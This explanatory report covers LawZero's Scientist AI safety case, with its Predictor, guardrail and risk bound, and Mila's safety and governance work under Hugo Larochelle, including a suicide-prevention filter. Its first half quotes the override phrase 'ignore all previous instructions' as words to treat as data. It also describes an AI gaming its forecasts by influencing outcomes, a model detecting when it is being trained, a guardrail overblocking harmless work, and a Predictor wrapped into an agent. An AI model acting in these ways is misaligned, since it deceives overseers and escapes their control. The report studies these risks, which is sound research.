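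If the Flat Earth Society wrote that the Earth was accelerating upwards, for example, the Predictor would learn that the society wrote this, and would have to assess separately whether it was true. People may make a claim because it is true, or out of error, self-interest or deceit. For the same reason, LawZero expects the Predictor to treat "ignore all previous instructions" as words that somebody wrote, not as a command.

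The second choice is never to reward the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer for Brazil who wants to forecast the World Cup correctly, and who can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. An AI rewarded for forecasts that came true could learn to do the same. LawZero would score the Predictor only against a fixed set of existing data, so that influencing events could not improve its score. The Predictor could still answer questions about what its forecasts might cause.

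The rule applies within a single training run. LawZero may add the observed results of earlier forecasts to a later version's training data as ordinary observations. Shaping that future data would not benefit the Predictor in its current training, but developers would need to avoid choosing between versions based on the results those versions produced.

### The case that it would be safe

LawZero released its safety case on 2 July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even after the guardrail has checked them, raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces one:

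probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If many Predictors were created at random and, before any training, grouped by loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R would be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous Predictors within a group. With invented figures of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

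Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would require many mistakes that fit together. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with the Predictor as its guardrail. The Predictor would have to misjudge about 100 dangerous replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If a random Predictor had an independent 1 per cent chance of making each mistake, the chance of it making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They also expect C to be small, because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for causing harm.

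The figure for the chatbot is much less reassuring than it looks because the mistakes of one neural network are rarely independent. A Predictor that underestimated the danger of flattery, for example, could make thousands of similar mistakes for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. But it does require R to be small, which they argue for but do not prove.

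The theorem takes only a few lines once one accepts that C has a limit. Finding out how large C and R are is harder, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either directly in practice. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

A simpler argument avoids C and R. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the ideal Bayesian answers, and its guardrail should then be as safe as one that used those answers. The argument does not cover Predictors whose training has not reached that point. It also assumes that the ideal answers would be safe to act on, which could be false if the data contained too little about a danger, or if many releases that each looked acceptable were harmful together.

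People also have to specify the harm that the guardrail looks for. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition that could withstand a determined search for loopholes would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They think a rougher definition is enough, because the Predictor can consider several readings of it and has no goal that would lead it to look for loopholes. This addresses the problem Bengio raised when he compared AI safety rules to contracts, provided the Predictor has no goals, though an agent it supervises might still look for loopholes.

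### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero's published case for Scientist AI is theoretical. Its researchers have specified what a method for sorting facts from claims must achieve, but have not published a finished one. They have yet to test whether the Predictor can judge ordinary claims about politics or human motives, for which there are few direct measurements. If it can't, it would be least reliable on many of the questions that matter most for safety.

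In one experiment on today's language models, LawZero's researchers found that the models can detect certain kinds of noise added to their internal activity. Developers sometimes use such noise in training, so LawZero raised the possibility that a model could detect when it was being trained. That would be a problem for any safety method that relies on observing a model's behaviour during training. The finding is another reason to want an alternative, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI works.

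LawZero promises its first products for 2027. It hopes to sell or supply a guardrail that monitors other AI systems, and to offer researchers a tool for generating hypotheses. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) reports that the organization is also working on agents that use the Predictor. The July safety case does not cover these agents.

### Three objections

Companies want AI that does work for them, and a system that only makes predictions may be too limited to compete. LawZero replies that companies could keep their agents and use Scientist AI to block dangerous actions. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a predictor could help choose informative scientific experiments without becoming an agent itself.

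The reply is persuasive for research, where an accurate forecast is useful even if a person has to act on it. A guardrail's task is harder because it must predict the effects of plans made by agents that may be more capable than it is. If its predictions are often uncertain, it will block a lot of harmless work, and customers will be tempted to raise the threshold. Refusing to act can also be dangerous. In the hospital example, delaying an urgent patch might leave the computers open to attack, and LawZero's researchers say that such cases need a separate analysis.

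*AI Safety* (2026) more modestly describes the guardrail as one part of a larger safety system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. That seems the right standard for a first product. A hospital would not have to rely only on the Predictor's estimate if its staff also checked patches and could undo a bad one.

Another worry, which Bengio and colleagues described in 2025, is that somebody could turn the Predictor into an agent. A user could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, carry out that action, report what happened and ask again. If a small program repeated these steps, it and the Predictor would together act as an agent. Bengio and his colleagues proposed guardrails, security around the system and laws to prevent this.

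LawZero now intends to build agents in much the same way, but with the goals in separate code that people can inspect and a guardrail that checks each action. This is safer than leaving the goals hidden inside a neural network. But the protection disappears if someone steals the model and removes the guardrail, so LawZero would have to guard its most capable models closely. Bengio, who in 2023 found it painful to question the free sharing of knowledge, would have to limit access to his own system.

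An agent might also emerge inside the Predictor without anyone intending it. LawZero's design includes an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements in ordinary language, like the steps of a proof. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and people can inspect the result. Bengio and colleagues accept that this would not expose beliefs the network could not put into words. They rely on the argument that a hidden agent would need too many coordinated errors to do serious harm. That argument again depends on the values of C and R, which have not been measured.

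Scientist AI may also arrive too late. In *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (October 2025), Bengio cited the evaluation group METR's finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every seven months, and extrapolated that agents could reach human level within five years. If the doubling continues, agents will handle tasks more than ten times as long by the end of 2027, when LawZero should have its first products.

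Bengio and colleagues address the problem of timing with "anytime preparedness", which means working on quick, partial solutions and slower, safer ones in parallel so that something better is available whenever it is needed. One quick option is to adapt an existing language model to the Predictor's task. This could produce a useful guardrail, but the model would already have learned to imitate people, so the safety case, which assumes a Predictor trained from scratch, would not apply to it.

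Bengio is also trying to gain time. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) connects Bengio's October appeal to employees of the leading AI companies with efforts to slow the release of unsafe models while researchers develop safer ones. LawZero does not control how fast those companies move, and the United States has rejected a pause.

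## Mila under Hugo Larochelle and its work on safety and governance

Mila took about five months to replace Bengio permanently. He stepped down on 28 March 2025 to make time for safety research, and the board appointed Laurent Charlin as interim scientific director the same day. Charlin is an associate professor of decision sciences at HEC Montréal who works on Bayesian statistics and on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products to users. According to HEC Montréal, he had belonged to Mila's Scientific Council since 2017.

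The search for a permanent director began the same day. Mila planned to consider its own faculty first and to recruit outside only if necessary. The seven-member selection committee chose Hugo Larochelle, who started on 2 September 2025. He was an adjunct professor at the Université de Montréal and a longtime member of Mila, but he had spent nearly a decade at Google. Mila did not say in its announcement whether the committee had needed to look outside.

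### Larochelle's career

Larochelle wrote his doctorate under Bengio and was then a postdoctoral researcher under Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto. He helped popularise autoregressive neural networks, which treat data as a sequence and give each element a probability that depends on the elements before it. The probability of a sentence is then the product of the probabilities of its words. Chatbots generate text by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from such probabilities.

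According to his official Mila profile, Larochelle also did early work on "zero-data" learning, in which a program attempts a task without having seen any examples of it. Chatbot users now rely on this ability whenever they ask for something unusual.

Larochelle co-founded Whetlab, a machine learning start-up that Twitter bought in 2015, and worked briefly in Twitter's machine learning group. In November 2016 he opened the Montreal office of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research units, and continued to lead research there after Brain merged with DeepMind in 2023. Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Mila’s Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won’t* that he left Google partly because it had become more reluctant to publish its research and work with universities. Larochelle found this understandable, given the commercial competition. His experience supports Bengio's claim that competition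 changes how AI companies behave, although Larochelle was talking about secrecy, not danger.

He still has ties to industry. Mila lists him as scientific lead at Adaption Labs and as an adviser to two start-ups, Tiptree Systems and Prizmal. Company posts have always been common among Mila's professors, but they matter more for a scientific director, who decides which researchers may affiliate with the institute and advises on its start-up programmes. He would need to step aside from decisions that affect those three companies.

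### What he wants Mila to do

Larochelle thinks universities should work on what companies neglect. Many company labs focus on training ever larger transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and selling them. He told Hemmadi that this leaves room for academic work on training methods that use much less energy and on systems that can keep learning. Universities can also apply AI in health care and the environment, where large profits may be far off.

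His case is stronger for ecology than for energy. Companies that spend billions on computing power have a strong incentive to make training cheaper and would quickly adopt any method that worked, but they have less reason to work on ecological tasks such as counting trees.

Larochelle uses a project that counts trees to explain a kind of research he calls "AI and x", where x is another field. With Mélisande Teng, a doctoral student, and Etienne Laliberté, an ecologist at the Université de Montréal, he has worked on models that identify trees in drone footage of a forest. Investors could use such models to check whether a forest planted to absorb carbon exists, since fraud is a concern in that market. Laliberté has founded a company, Rubisco AI, to sell the technology.

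One of the papers on Larochelle's profile compares ways to outline individual trees in plantations, temperate forests and tropical forests. Without adaptation, a large general-purpose image model did no better than a model built for the task. Adapting it and adding data on terrain and tree height both looked promising. The result fits his view that researchers can now get far by combining an existing AI system with specialised data, but it also shows why they still need to know the field.

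In BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*, Larochelle said he was there to "nudge" researchers in interesting directions, as he had done with a team of independent researchers at Google. He does not expect to give orders, which suits an institute whose professors choose their own subjects.

Larochelle's other priority is to help professors and students turn research into companies. Mila's venture fund with Inovia aims to raise US$100 million and back at least 55 start-ups from the three national AI institutes (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*).

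In September 2026 the federal government also made Mila responsible for open-source AI, meaning AI that people can typically download, modify and use for free. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, put the new funding "in the tens of millions", though McLauchlan's *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* (2026) reports that the funding was still being negotiated. Mila (2026) announced an open-source project with Mozilla on the same day.

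Open source suits Larochelle, who left Google partly over openness. It is harder to reconcile with Bengio's view that developers should restrict access to the most capable models. The two positions are compatible as long as Mila works on modest tools, but they would conflict if it helped release a model close to the most powerful ones.

On 8 October 2026, Mila and Inria announced closer cooperation between Canada and France on AI research (Mila, 2026).

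### How his view of risk compares with Bengio's

Larochelle said little about the dangers of AI in his first interviews as director, while Bengio was warning of human extinction. Larochelle told BetaKit that he was "vigilant" about some aspects of AI, but that businesses could already adopt it widely. He called AI "a key for bringing more intelligence into our economy".

Larochelle's tone plainly differs from Bengio's, but these remarks do not show that he rejects Bengio's argument. Someone can welcome AI in today's offices and still fear much more capable agents, and the strictest rules Bengio has proposed would apply only to very powerful systems.

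Larochelle's research touches on the same questions. One paper on his profile, *BRIDGE*, estimates how difficult tasks are for AI from which models can solve them. It uses a formula from educational testing:

probability that a model solves a task = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. Larochelle and his co-authors found that b rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need for the task, so they could convert a model's ability into hours of human work. By this measure, the length of the tasks that models have an even chance of solving doubles about every six months. That is close to METR's seven-month figure, which Bengio used to argue that time was short, so he and Larochelle agree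 on the trend, whatever Larochelle concludes from it.

He also works on tools that automate parts of research. *ReviewerToo*, another paper on his profile, had an AI system judge 1,963 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference. The system matched the decision to accept or reject 81.8 per cent of the time, against 83.9 per cent for the average human reviewer, but was weaker at judging whether a method was new. *Lacuna* helps researchers turn a vague idea into a research proposal. These tools are far less capable than the tireless AI researchers that worry Bengio, but they are steps towards automating AI research. Their makers present them as aids to science.

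### Policy work and training

Mila was working on the social effects of AI before Bengio began warning about catastrophe. Mila has claimed that it created the 2018 Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI with the Université de Montréal, but its *AI for humanity* says only that Mila "supported" the declaration, along with most of Quebec's AI organisations. The declaration sets out ethical principles based on ten values, including privacy, equity, democratic participation and prudence, the value closest to Bengio's later concerns. The principles are not binding, and Mila acknowledged that the declaration needed "tangible action". One practical result is a summer school on AI and human rights that Mila runs with the university.

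Benjamin Prud'homme, a lawyer, leads Mila's work on safety and governance as vice-president of policy, safety and global affairs. His duties, as listed in SCAI's *Benjamin PRUD'HOMME* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, are mostly about governance, public education and responsible AI, even though his title includes "safety". In 2023 he co-edited the book *Missing Links in AI Governance* with UNESCO, and he has contributed to the International AI Safety Report that Bengio chairs.

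His portfolio includes Biasly, which deals with misogynistic language, and other applied projects that aim to combat modern slavery, map wildfire risk and help families find financial aid.

In 2024–25 Mila started an AI Policy Fellowship, which paired 13 people from universities, industry, government and civil society with its researchers. One fellow, Helen Hayes, wrote a brief on protecting young people who use chatbots. She drew on a national assembly of Canadians aged 17 to 23 and a comparison of laws in different countries, and Adam Oberman, a Mila professor, was one of her advisers. In the brief, which Mila published, she proposed that Parliament revive two earlier federal bills, on online harms and consumer privacy, and amend them to require chatbot makers to design for safety and for their users' ages. She also proposed an independent oversight body.

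Larochelle opened the programme's first conference on 15 January 2026. According to Mila, he said that science depends on claims that evidence can prove false, and that public policy should show the same respect for facts. That is a good rule for judging a school programme or a chatbot filter, but it is harder to follow for the catastrophes Bengio fears, because a decisive test would require one to happen.

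Charlin also spoke at the conference and warned that AI might manipulate students while tailoring lessons to them. "The genie is out of the bottle", he said, and he called for robust systems rather than bans. His position did not necessarily conflict with Bengio's, who had suggested bans in 2023 only for highly advanced AI that might develop its own goals.

Mila also trains officials and professionals. Its courses include TRAIL, which teaches responsible AI to professionals and managers, and one that helps civil servants use AI to become more productive. Mila counted 9,677 "learners" in 2024–25, but that figure includes people who attended conferences, so it measures reach better than learning. Since 2024 Mila has also run an AI policy advice programme with CIFAR, which coordinates the federal AI strategy. Mila reported that the programme had helped more than 20 public bodies and civil society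 groups.

### Canada's AI Safety Institute

The federal government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) at Mila's offices on 12 November 2024, when Bengio was still scientific director. Mila (2024) explained that CAISI has two research streams. In one, CIFAR funds projects that researchers propose, and in the other, the National Research Council does research for the government, for example on cybersecurity. CAISI cannot regulate companies. Research Money's *Canadian AI safety institute aims to build community of researchers* describes its role as funding research and informing policy.

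Mila helps lead CAISI's research but does not run the institute. Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal and an associate member of Mila, became co-director of the CIFAR stream in December 2024, according to Mila's *Catherine Régis Appointed Co-Director of the CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2024). The other co-director, Nicolas Papernot, belongs to the Vector Institute in Toronto. They used the International AI Safety Report to choose their first topics, so Bengio's work influenced the programme even though he did not direct it.

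The early projects include a tool to detect foreign interference, research on models that memorise private data, and work on aligning AI with human values, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. Others deal with AI agents, the systems Bengio worries about most. In June 2026 the government promised CAISI another $50 million.

Mila also receives a federal grant for its AI Safety Studio. Mila (2025) called the funder the "Canadian Institute for Safe AI", apparently a mistranslation of CAISI's name. A Mila member therefore helps to direct research at CAISI, which also funds some of Mila's work. A co-director from Toronto and a council with members from several institutions limit any one person's influence.

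### A suicide-prevention filter for chatbots

The AI Safety Studio has produced Mila's most concrete safety work since the handover. It is one of three studios that Mila set up in the summer of 2025, before Larochelle arrived, to turn research into practical tools. The other two work on humanity and the climate. Mila announced the safety studio's first project that October, on the danger that chatbots pose to young people in distress.

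University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer* gives the example of Adam Raine, an American teenager who died by suicide. His family sued OpenAI, alleging that long conversations with its chatbot had deepened his distress. Simona Gandrabur, who leads the studio, said that chatbot makers' own protections tend to weaken over long use. Her team is therefore building separate filters that can check the user's message before the chatbot receives it and the chatbot's reply before the user sees it. The filters can then block the exchange or steer the user towards help.

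In March 2026 the studio asked outsiders for ideas at a seven-day hackathon, where 333 people in 80 teams tested and improved safeguards, according to Mila's *Building Safer AI for Youth Mental Health*. In June Mila partnered with ROOST, a non-profit that makes open-source safety tools. Pisano said in ROOST's *Strengthening the Global Safety Commons* (2026) that AI safety "should not be left to a handful of large companies".

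On 9 July 2026, Mila and ROOST released an early version of the filter for developers to add to their chatbots (Mila, 2026). It checks replies for text that encourages suicide or gives instructions for it. The filter uses BERT, a type of language model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so a small company can afford it.

The developers tested the filter on 1,200 synthetic examples that they had kept out of its training. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports an F1 score of 0.99. This score combines precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful replies that the filter flags:

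F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The filter missed roughly one harmful reply in nine (a recall of about 0.89) on a smaller set of indirect and coded cases that people wrote by hand.

These results are promising, but real conversations will be harder. The training examples were synthetic too, and may resemble the test examples more than they resemble what chatbots write. Harmful replies are also much rarer in practice. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful and the filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would then raise about 100 false alarms for every harmful reply it caught. Developers can adjust the filter to raise fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more harmful replies.

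A more serious limitation is that the filter evaluates only one reply at a time. The Raine family's complaint was about long conversations, in which each reply might look acceptable even though the whole exchange did harm. Mila and ROOST plan later versions that evaluate the conversation as it develops, including the user's messages. Gandrabur called the first version "not a finished answer". The studio still kept its promise to release a filter within a year, and it published the model so that others could check it.

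### How central safety is

Safety is a secondary part of Mila's research. The website for Mila's *Rapport d'impact 2025-2026* lists six strategic priorities: health, responsible AI, environment and energy, AI for science, language and images, and robotics. Safety falls under responsible AI, which Mila's *Responsible AI* describes as research to make AI more "trustworthy, safe, and fair", including work on bias and on models that state falsehoods with confidence.

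In November 2024, Mila counted more than 30 professors and 50 researchers working at the intersection of "trust, security, and artificial intelligence". That description is broad enough to include people who study privacy or fairness and have no particular interest in catastrophic risk. Bengio was still director at the time, so the count doesn't show whether Mila's safety work has grown or shrunk under Larochelle.

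In January 2026 Mila called mental-health safeguards for chatbots a top research priority, according to BetaKit's *Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact*. Its own safety projects thus deal mainly with harm to people who use AI now, which is closer to what the three dissenting Mila professors asked for in 2023 than to Bengio's main concern, loss of control. Bengio has taken much of the work on that problem to LawZero. Mila's leaders nevertheless listed LawZero's launch and the International AI Safety Report among the institute's achievements for 2024–25, and Mila raised nearly $2 million in donations that year to support his work on safety and public policy.

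Mila's researchers are presenting papers on a wide range of subjects at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference that meets in Sydney in December 2026. Mila (2026) counted more than 90 at the main conference. *HoloGene* reconstructs gene activity in three dimensions, and *ForceFlow* teaches robots to use touch. Blake Richards, one of the dissenting professors, co-wrote *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion*. *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* falls under responsible AI. Of the titles Mila lists for the opening sessions, *Dialectics of Alignment* is the most plainly about safety. It is about using a model's knowledge of unsafe material to make the model safer.

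Other papers may make AI agents more capable. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, for example, studies how to train agents through rewards, the method Bengio blames for AI systems having goals that nobody chose. University researchers usually work with much smaller models than the leading companies do, so their work poses little direct danger. But they publish their methods, which those companies can use.
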